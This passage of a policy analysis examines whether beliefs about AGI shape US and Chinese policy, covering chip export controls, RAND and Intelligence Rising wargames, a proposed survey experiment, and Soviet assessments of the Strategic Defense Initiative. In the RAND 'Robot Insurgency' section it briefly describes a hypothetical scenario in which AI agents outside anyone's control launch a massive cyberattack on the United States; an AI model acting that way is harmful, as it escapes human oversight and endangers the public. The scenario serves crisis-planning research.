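Someone who doubts AGI may instead dismiss the laboratories' ambitions as marketing. Zhu himself says that most people use "AGI" to raise money, according to Geopolitechs. Suppose two analysts see a 50 percent chance that a laboratory is seriously pursuing AGI, and both think a serious laboratory would announce that goal 90 percent of the time. If the first analyst thinks an unserious laboratory would announce it 10 percent of the time, the announcement raises that analyst's estimate to 90 percent. If the second thinks an unserious laboratory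 would announce it 60 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 60 percent.

DeepSeek is a useful case because Liang was already calling AGI its destination in early 2025, when its parent company provided all its funding. With no outside investors to impress, he had less reason to exaggerate. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, Liang expressed the same devotion to AGI in private in May 2026, but he was speaking to investors and so may have had more reason to exaggerate.

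The forum post about the Five-Year Plan shows how a prior belief can shape the reading of a very small piece of evidence. The plan gave AGI less than half a sentence. The post's author thought this meant the planners probably didn't understand AGI, but found the sentence "concerning nonetheless". A commenter replied that the plan's term is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

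### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. An American who believes that AGI is near and decisive may reason that China's leaders are intelligent, have seen the same results and must have drawn the same conclusion. SCSP came close to this in its memo, where it took for granted that the two countries were competing for AGI and compared how well each had organized to win.

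Sheehan gives a reason to doubt that Chinese leaders think this way. He told Thompson that after each safety incident or solved math problem, Americans immediately ask whether it means AGI is close. He said China's leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind.

Skeptics of AGI can also wrongly assume that Xi's advisers share their doubts. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

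Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks people in the United States and China imagine AGI in terms of what their country already has. The United States has plenty of chips, and Americans tend to expect a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. China has fewer advanced chips but a strong robotics industry, and its researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through machines that learn from the physical world. Qian concludes that neither side is well placed to recognize what the other is building. For example, an American who watched only for giant training clusters could miss Chinese progress in robotics.

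The Chinese and American approaches also partly overlap. Thompson notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could govern its own improvement, which is close to the American idea. If a shortage of chips explains China's preference for robots, that preference could change once the shortage ends.

### Could a mistaken estimate start a race?

Beijing's choices depend partly on what it thinks Washington is doing. Lu describes American policy as more purposeful than many Americans would. He writes that the United States began laying the groundwork for AGI under Obama in 2016 and continued through Trump's first term to the Stargate data centers and the Genesis Mission, which brings advanced models into government research. SCSP, by contrast, had complained that Washington preferred pilot programs to moonshots. Lu and SCSP each saw a determined pursuit of AGI in the other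 country and a less direct one at home.

Other Chinese writers think the United States is trying to keep its lead. Zhou's essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), describes Stargate as a $500 billion effort to consolidate the American advantage. In *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in September that Chinese experts thought both the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused to stop were trying to contain China. If they believe that, nothing Americans say about the pace of AI could reassure them. But these are public statements, and Xi and his advisers may privately believe something else.

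Misreadings like these could produce the race that each side fears. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but Washington puts the chance at 50 percent. In the earlier illustration of RAND's model, when the penalty for accelerating is 40, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will too. Washington therefore accelerates when it should have held back. Once Beijing sees this, its best response is to accelerate as well. American analysts would then see China accelerating and conclude that their estimate had been right.

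Some evidence suggests that the two countries react to each other this way. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that each often takes the other's new military AI as pressure to spend as much or more, and that they could "win the race but lose security". Schaefer quotes an article in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's journal, about the "extraordinary measures" that the Five-Year Plan demands in chips and other technologies. The article's author points out that the United States uses unconventional means too, citing the CHIPS Act and "Project Genesis".

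But these examples concern weapons and industrial policy, not AGI. China also set up its first big semiconductor fund in 2014, long before American officials spoke of a race to AGI, so such talk can't explain all of China's drive for self-reliance.

The claim that American talk of an AI race has caused China to race for AGI, or will, is still conjecture. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris in which the American and Chinese teams raced because both believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power. The exercise shows how this belief can drive a race among people who hold it, but not whether China's leaders hold it. China's Five-Year Plan is modest evidence against a strong effect. American officials and executives had talked of an AI arms race and a new Manhattan Project for about a year before the plan appeared,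 yet it gave general AI only half a sentence.

The plan came out six months before Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so any response to his remark could only appear in later documents. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would watch for the government or major investors radically centralizing resources and changing their public tone. The feasibility studies for giant computing clusters are a small step in that direction. If officials built such a cluster for a single laboratory and cited America's pursuit of superintelligence as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence of a race and of what had started it.

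## What officials and exercise players did with these beliefs

Officials in Washington have had to choose policies without knowing whether Beijing wants to reach AGI first. Their main tool has been control over the chips used to train and run AI. Since 2022 they have tightened, loosened and then retightened that control.

| Date | US measure | Foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
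| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| June 2026 | Order that made Anthropic withdraw two models | Tighter until July 1 |
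| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

The people who made these decisions disagreed about AGI, so the record offers a rough test of whether such beliefs affect policy.

### The controls under Biden

The Biden administration announced its controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AGI was still an unusual subject in Washington. But some of the officials behind the controls had been thinking about very powerful AI for years. Transformer, drawing on reporting by Wired, traces the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who by 2025 expected AGI within a couple of years.

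These officials also had reasons that did not depend on AGI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and where Matheny had worked, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Anyone who expected ordinary AI to improve weapons and intelligence work could have supported both recommendations.

AGI became a more common concern in the Biden administration after ChatGPT. Transformer describes a strategy of using chips as a chokepoint to stop China from reaching AGI first. In January 2025, in its last days, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the current rules, it would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licenses and added controls on the parameters of certain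 AI models. This would have burdened allies and American companies as well as China, which is much easier to justify if a rival's lead could be decisive.

### The turn toward exports

Trump's officials dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested. Sacks and Krishnan wanted the world to use American technology, and the administration's AI Action Plan that summer sought "global dominance" largely through wide adoption of American products. If AGI was not imminent, officials had less reason to keep chips from potential customers.

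However, the same administration had halted H20 sales in April, even though Nvidia had designed the chip to fall within American limits. It reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A change of mind about AGI is unlikely to explain such a quick reversal.

Later in 2025 Nvidia won permission to sell China a version of the H200, one of its more powerful chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications that met certain security conditions. By May 11 it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia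 and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

The approved chips would fill eight clusters of 100,000, which would alarm anyone who shares Amodei's beliefs. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). An analyst who counted approvals at that point would have greatly overestimated how many of these chips China had. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

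### The measures of 2026

In June 2026 the administration began to restrict access to American models as well. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

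These measures are hard to reconcile with a race for market share. The administration wanted the world to use American AI, yet it kept some of the best American models off the market for almost three weeks, just as Z.ai released GLM-5.2. This doesn't show that officials had come to expect AGI, because a model that can break into computer networks is reason enough to worry about who uses it.

The November rule closed the gap that had let Chinese companies use restricted chips in other countries' data centers. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

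BIS treats computing power as significant when its total processing performance exceeds 12 million. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. An official worried only about a Chinese AGI program could have set the threshold much higher, particularly since the rule counts linked data centers together. A threshold this low also covers ordinary cloud customers, which suggests BIS had a broader aim.

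In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the restricted hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips". Trump had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI two months earlier, and BIS used it where it would once have written "AI". The phrase's appearance in official documents therefore doesn't by itself show that the administration had adopted Aschenbrenner's view. In the same announcement, BIS promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology", which was Krishnan's goal.

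The rest of the policy is just as mixed. The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model parameters, five months after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Chinese companies can therefore still apply to buy H200s, though Washington has made it harder for them to rent similar chips in Malaysia.

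### Did beliefs cause these choices or justify them?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had held American companies back in a close race. That may be a good argument for the decision, but R1 came out too late to have been the reason for it.

The reasons for the chip controls are harder to establish. Policy loosened when officials who expected AGI soon gave way to officials who didn't, as we would expect if their beliefs affected it. But the new officials also had different friends and investments. Anthropic, whose views had matched the Biden administration's, competes with Chinese laboratories, while Nvidia, whose views matched Sacks's, sells chips to them. Each company's opinion about China suits its business, so a policy that follows that opinion also serves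 the company's commercial interests.

It is also hard to tell from the H200 approvals what officials believed. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An official might do that because he believed American chips would keep China dependent, or because he wanted to please Nvidia. If both explanations make the behavior equally likely, the report gives no reason to favor either one.

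Companies were using the idea of a Chinese AGI program long before it shaped policy. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." That judgment doesn't establish what Altman believed, but it does show that officials could discount an alarming claim about AGI from someone with an interest in making it.

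Companies also made the argument without invoking AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the general method as an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

That remark suggests another explanation, that officials were simply hostile to China. Hostility could explain why both administrations wanted to beat China, but not why one restricted chips that the other sold, since both were hostile. Hostility may also be less uniform than it seems. In December 2022, two months after the first controls, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts for *The Elusive Consensus* (2026) and found only weak evidence of agreement about the Chinese threat. But they asked about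 China's foreign infrastructure program, not AI, and the policymakers in their sample had served under Bush, Obama and Trump, so the officials who wrote Biden's controls could still have been unusually hostile.

A scandal probably explains much of the November rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid allegations about his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule themselves. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

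Beliefs about AGI probably helped turn controls on one country into a proposed system for the whole world by January 2025, but they poorly explain the reversals since then. Lobbying, bargaining with China and quarrels between departments explain those at least as well. Even for the Biden years, much of the evidence is what officials told reporters as they left office, when they had a record to defend. A memo written before a decision, showing what its author would have recommended if AGI were twenty years away, would be much stronger evidence.

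### RAND's crisis exercises

In an exercise, researchers can watch people form a recommendation instead of reconstructing years later how they reached it. RAND's "Day After AGI" series puts players in a simulated meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time in the program's first year or so. There have now been hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

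RAND describes the format in its report on one of the scenarios, *Robot Insurgency*. Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours without preparation. Each represents a department but does not have to imitate its real head. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an expert briefs the group on a crisis. The players discuss options from their staffs and recommend a course to the president. The crisis then develops, and they discuss it and make a recommendation again. Notetakers record the discussion.

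RAND ran the scenario most relevant to China, *Two Moonshots*, six times. Players first learned from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months, nearly four times the amount in Alibaba's three-year plan for cloud and AI infrastructure. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

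Altman's 2017 pitch combined the same two elements, a Chinese crash program and an American company that needed money. The players had similar trouble deciding what to believe. They had to judge whether a 12-month program was technically plausible, and then whether the company had built what it claimed. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and assess whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

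Three beliefs shaped what they recommended, according to RAND:

- **First-mover advantage.** Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also readier to consider options that could destabilize relations with China.
- **Safety.** Players who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.
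- **Time.** How quickly players thought the government had to act depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

Many of these differences resemble the ones between Amodei, Lifland and Marcus, but the players were all responding to the same intelligence report. Real analysts also argue about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. In the scenario, the players' own intelligence agencies told them that it was, but they still disagreed about how much that would matter.

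Players agreed more readily on domestic measures. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. Sullivan and Feldman also list electricity and investment among their priorities for most possible worlds.

In *Robot Insurgency*, an exercise RAND ran four times, a huge cyberattack hit the United States, and at first nobody could tell who was behind it. Players had to rely heavily on their priors, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. A game week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. By then, a player who was sure of China's guilt might have advised the president to retaliate against China for an attack it had not carried out.

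### Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge and Oxford helped create *Intelligence Rising*, a longer game in which typically four teams compete to develop "radically transformative AI". The teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google or Baidu. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), an independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about 43 games, which took almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024.

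Races usually developed. Companies assured governments that they took safety seriously but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of model parameters or research secrets was among the most common events, and governments reacted slowly. Teams could sometimes agree to slow down, but deception was common and trust was hard to maintain. Blocs formed around the two countries, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winning side from deploying its AI.

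That last pattern supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear that an attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence would provoke an attack. The facilitators became much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran the games, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also noted. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

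Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there were several winners, which fits Marcus's view better. But the pace of research in a game depends on its rules. If the designers had made research harder to steal or let early gains compound faster, one team might have pulled ahead more often, so the result is weak evidence about whether a real lead would last.

The game also builds in some of the beliefs it might seem to test. Its designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they gave players race-like conditions. Players who doubt that transformative AI is coming soon still have to compete for it. *Intelligence Rising* gives some evidence of what people may do once they accept that premise, but it can't show whether accepting it changed their behavior, because no group played without it.

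### Why the exercises cannot isolate the effect of beliefs

The players in RAND's exercise disagreed about AGI, which makes its results more useful here. But RAND did not measure the players' beliefs beforehand or assign beliefs at random, so the link between belief and recommendation has several possible explanations. A belief in first-mover advantage may have made some players aggressive. Others may have been hostile to China from the start, and therefore both feared a Chinese lead and favored a tough response. Still others may have chosen a tough response first and then settled on first-mover advantage as the best argument for it. With real officials, too, it is hard to tell whether such beliefs lead to their policies or justify them afterward.

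The small number of runs makes the problem worse. At the usual group size, six runs would involve 60 to 96 people, but the people in each run heard one another's arguments, and one persuasive former general could sway the whole group. In some respects, then, RAND has six observations rather than 60 to 96.

Players keep their own opinions when they act a part. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. A player who thinks AGI is a fantasy may have similar trouble representing an official who thinks it is two years away.

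These limits are reasonable for exercises meant to help governments prepare. RAND wanted to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would need in a crisis, and a two-hour discussion among varied experts can reveal a good deal about that.

### An experiment that could

Lin and Ralston's survey method could be a better way to study the effect of beliefs. They asked experts how threatening China's infrastructure program was, and randomly assigned each expert to read one of several versions of a Chinese official's defense of it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including hostility to China, so a difference in their answers is probably due to what they read.

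In an experiment on AGI, researchers could start by asking participants, a week before the exercise, about their timelines, views of first-mover advantage, attitudes to China and preferred policies. They would then randomly assign each person one of four briefings. Half the participants would read that a panel of forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 60 percent, and the other half that the panel put it at 5 percent. Within each half, some would read that a lead had a 50 percent chance of being decisive, and others that it had a 10 percent chance because rivals would catch up. The researchers would have to tell participants afterward that the panel was invented.

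Everyone would then read the same intelligence report about China. If participants accepted the briefings and gave China a 30 percent chance of being first, their threat estimates should be these:

| Chance of transformative AI by 2030 | Lead decisive: 50% | Lead decisive: 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.75% | 0.15% |

Before discussing anything, participants would write down their estimates of the threat and choose among measures such as export controls, talks with China and sabotage. If a measure were justified only by an estimate above 5 percent, only the participants who had read that AGI was near and that a lead would be decisive should favor it. If the briefings changed people's estimates but not their recommendations, that would suggest people mostly use beliefs about AGI to justify policies they already prefer.

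A briefing can't replace a belief that someone has held for years, so researchers would have to ask participants again afterward what they believed. If some ignored the briefing, its effect would look smaller than the effect of a sincere belief. Researchers could instead tell participants to assume that AGI was near, whatever they believed. The answers would show what participants think follows from that premise, which is useful for planning but is weaker evidence of how their own beliefs affect them.

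The experiment would need more people than *Two Moonshots* had. If believing that a lead is decisive raised support for a measure from 40 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 200 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standards. Testing whether the effect depends on the timeline, as the table predicts, could take about 800. Lin and Ralston reached 1,270 experts, though only 255 were policymakers. At two hours each, the 1,400 hours that Girven reports would amount to about 700 places in RAND's exercises.

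After answering alone, participants could meet in groups, some made up of people who had received the same briefing and others mixed. Researchers could then learn whether discussion brings recommendations closer together or makes them more extreme. Meanwhile, RAND could add a short questionnaire before each of its existing exercises. The answers would show whether players who arrive believing in a first-mover advantage recommend tougher measures than players who are equally hostile to China but don't hold that belief. They would be less useful than random assignment for determining whether the belief leads players to their recommendations or only serves to justify them.

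## Soviet assessments of the Strategic Defense Initiative

Records made at the time are usually better evidence of what officials believed than their later recollections. Few such records about AI are public, but historians have many from the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defense program nicknamed Star Wars. Soviet leaders had to decide how much to fear a technology that might never work but could upset the balance of power if it did.

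### What Reagan proposed

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by intercepting ballistic missiles in flight. He warned that they might not finish before the end of the century (*They Called It Star Wars*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A year later the Pentagon set up an organization to run research on ground-based weapons and on satellites armed with lasers or small interceptor rockets. *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a RAND study by Lambeth and Lewis (1988), put the five-year research budget at $26 billion.

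The program's goals were more modest than those in Reagan's speech. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) that SDI did not aim to protect the whole population against a determined Soviet attack. Officials hoped to develop defenses that cost less than the missiles needed to get past them, then negotiate with Moscow to replace missiles with defenses on both sides.

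Experts disputed whether engineers could make lasers, sensors and computers powerful enough and combine them into a weapon, and whether that weapon would still work against Soviet countermeasures. An expert who was optimistic about lasers could therefore still doubt SDI. Jon Jacky argued in a 1985 article, which he later included in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, that software was another problem. By American estimates, the defense might need several million lines of code, which would have to work the first time in a war that nobody could rehearse.

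### What the Soviet assessors thought

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defense industry. Podvig finds that Moscow never had a single view of the program.

Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission asked a panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The panel thought that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet scientists had spent much of the 1970s on a laser for missile defense, and the government had ended the project in 1978 because the laser could not stop a warhead. That failure gave them good reason to doubt Reagan's plan, though it was weaker evidence about what Americans could do.

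Velikhov also helped organize a public study group that included Roald Sagdeev, head of the Institute of Space Research, and the defense analyst Andrei Kokoshin. Soviet scientists said in a public report that they could trick or overcome SDI for "a fraction" of its cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Although members of the Sagdeev-Kokoshin group doubted that SDI would work as a shield, they had warned in a 1983 draft that a space-based system could also be a weapon of attack, particularly for a first strike.

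Parts of the General Staff feared that SDI could be used to attack targets on the ground. Instead of SDI, Soviet officials often spoke of "space-strike weapons", a term that covered anything in orbit that could hit such targets. One general warned that an attack from space could come too fast for the General Staff to make key decisions.

SDI also helped the defense ministries get money, which gave them another reason to take it seriously. The Ministry of General Machine Building made missiles and spacecraft, and the Ministry of Radio Industry made radars and missile defenses. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) cites a fivefold increase in funding for "space defense" research in 1984, while total spending on science and technology stayed the same. One recipient said in late 1985 that he had six times as much money for SDI-related research as the year before.

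### The July 1985 programs

On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs. The Ministry of Radio Industry received D-20, which covered ground-based defenses such as the system around Moscow and short-range interceptors to protect missile silos. The Ministry of General Machine Building received SK-1000, which covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. SK-1000 also included studies of space-strike weapons, the kind of weapon Soviet officers feared from the Americans.

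The Soviet leaders wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case they needed a missile defense of their own, but they did not commit to deploying it. They were also concerned about Washington's debate over whether to stop observing the limits in SALT II, an earlier arms treaty. Officials who thought missile defenses would make war more likely had no workable alternative to offer.

Many of the projects in SK-1000 were older than SDI. The program included the Mir space station, the Energiya heavy rocket and almost every Soviet satellite program. Podvig thinks the industry probably saw including its projects as a way to secure its funding. An American analyst who judged Soviet fear of SDI by the size of SK-1000 would therefore have overestimated that fear.

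### Gorbachev's question and the Reykjavik summit

On March 24, 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked a small group of colleagues whether they should stop being afraid of SDI. According to the Gorbachev Foundation's record of the meeting, he said the Americans were counting on Soviet fear and using it to wear the country out. He added that a system to destroy SDI would cost only 10 percent as much, though the record contains no calculation to support that figure. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, replied that, according to his information, SDI was an offensive system.

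Gorbachev was preparing a televised speech at the time, and much of the discussion was about what he should tell the public, so his remarks are weaker evidence of private confidence than they seem. He also told the group that they must not ruin the country any further through military spending, a concern he had less reason to exaggerate in a closed meeting.

In October 1986 Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik and offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory, but Reagan refused. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviets had tied all progress on nuclear arms to a single package that focused on "killing" SDI.

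Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, that there would be "only the package", according to notes that the National Security Archive published as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*. Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, had considered and rejected a separate deal on medium-range missiles in Europe. The Politburo also asked the military and the defense industry to speed up work on ways to defeat SDI. By October 30, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research, but the National Security Archive judges that it was too late for a deal. The Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and the American military opposed abolishing ballistic missiles.

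### Sakharov's argument and the end of the package

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, returned to Moscow in December 1986 after nearly seven years of internal exile for his political activity, and spoke at an international forum there in February 1987. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, he called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. He thought the Soviet Union could defeat it with decoys, more warheads, space mines and missiles whose engines burned out sooner. But he did not rule out that SDI might unexpectedly succeed, and he expected neither country to give up its research.

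Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should abandon the package, which tied missile cuts to limits on SDI, regardless of how likely SDI was to work. If the Soviet Union agreed to the cuts and the United States did not deploy SDI, he thought both countries would be better off. If the United States did deploy it, the Soviet Union could stop the cuts, build mobile missiles and attack SDI's satellites. Sakharov thought this would leave the Soviet Union no worse off than if it had kept the package.

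Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* notes that Soviet leaders endorsed Sakharov's view two weeks later. Others had been urging the same change. On February 25, Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum that the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls the most powerful argument for untying the package. Yakovlev did not base his case on SDI or Soviet security.

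The Politburo met the next day. The notes, published as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, do not mention Sakharov. Ligachev and Gorbachev wanted to win over public opinion, especially in Western Europe, and to offset the damage from the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing. Nobody said that SDI had turned out to be harmless. Before he decided to negotiate separately over the SS-20s, the Soviet medium-range missiles, Gorbachev even said, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI."

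Gorbachev announced the change within days, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated those missiles. The treaty did not limit Soviet intercontinental missiles, so the Politburo could accept it without deciding whether SDI would work. Podvig thinks Moscow effectively dropped the SDI issue at the Washington summit where the two men signed the treaty. But Soviet negotiators continued to link SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989.

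### From imitation to countermeasures

In the summer of 1987, the Soviet leadership approved two new programs that came out of work the Politburo had ordered after Reykjavik. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") was meant to help missiles get through a defense, using options such as shorter engine burns, decoys, gliding warheads and rotating the missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") was meant to develop ways to attack the defense's satellites. Most of the projects used proven technology.

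The Soviets estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. This comparison makes countermeasures look cheaper than they were, because SK-1000 included a space station and many satellites unrelated to SDI, and because changes to missiles were part of D-20.

Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts in their long-range missiles. But the plans can't fully explain the end of the package, because the Politburo agreed to that about five months before the Defense Council received the finished proposals.

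The history of Skif-DM, an 80-ton spacecraft for testing parts of a laser weapon, shows how much priorities had changed. In 1985 officials ordered engineers to launch it early, even if it was little more than a mockup. In February 1987 a state commission canceled the experiments that resembled weapons tests, probably because they would have embarrassed Soviet negotiators. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

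### What a response would have cost

In November 1987 the CIA estimated what several possible Soviet responses to SDI would cost over ten years. It assumed the Soviets would use existing or nearly ready technology, and it did not judge whether any of the responses would defeat SDI.

| Response | Example | Cost in billions of 1982 rubles |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the defense | Intercontinental missiles carrying about 11,500 warheads | 73 |
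| Go around it | 320 bombers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 |
| Attack satellites from the ground | 200 converted SS-20 missiles | 3 |
| Attack satellites from the ground | 700 to 1,200 new interceptors | 16 to 25 |
| Attack satellites from orbit | 60 space mines | 6 |
| Build a nationwide defense | 3,200 ground-based interceptors | 50 |

Some of these totals include weapons that the Soviet Union would have bought anyway. The CIA expected it to spend about half of the 73 billion rubles on missiles even without SDI.

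The CIA thought Moscow would combine several responses. A limited mix would cost less than 35 billion rubles and have only a modest effect on the economy, but a comprehensive response could cost well over 100 billion. What Moscow could afford depended on its other military spending. If the economy grew by 2.5 percent a year and the military's share of it stayed the same, freezing other military spending would leave about 185 billion rubles for a response in the 1990s. If other military spending grew by 2 percent a year, only about 40 billion would be left, enough for the limited mix but not for the comprehensive response.

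Lambeth and Lewis estimated that offsetting one possible American system would cost the equivalent of $12 billion over two decades. Imitating SDI could cost at least ten times as much. Gorbachev, the CIA and RAND all thought the Soviet Union could afford a limited response, though the CIA warned that Soviet claims of a quick, cheap answer were probably misleading for anything larger.

Because countermeasures were cheaper than imitation, a Soviet skeptic could support countermeasures and still oppose imitation. Similarly, Analyst B would pay for cheap planning against superintelligence but not for expensive preparations.

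### Why doubt about SDI did not settle the threat

Even if SDI could not stop a full Soviet attack, it might have stopped retaliation weakened by an American first strike. Suppose the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and SDI could intercept 2,000. If the Soviets struck first, 8,000 would get through. If an American first strike had already destroyed three-quarters of the Soviet warheads, 2,500 would remain and only 500 would get through. If a treaty had previously cut the Soviet total to 5,000, a first strike that destroyed three-quarters of them would leave 1,250, and SDI could intercept them all.

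This explains why officials who doubted SDI could still refuse to cut missiles unless it was limited. Sakharov replied that decoys and space mines would also help a retaliatory strike, and that a first strike would not necessarily leave Soviet forces so weak. The dispute was therefore partly about how many Soviet missiles would survive a first strike, which nobody could determine by testing American lasers.

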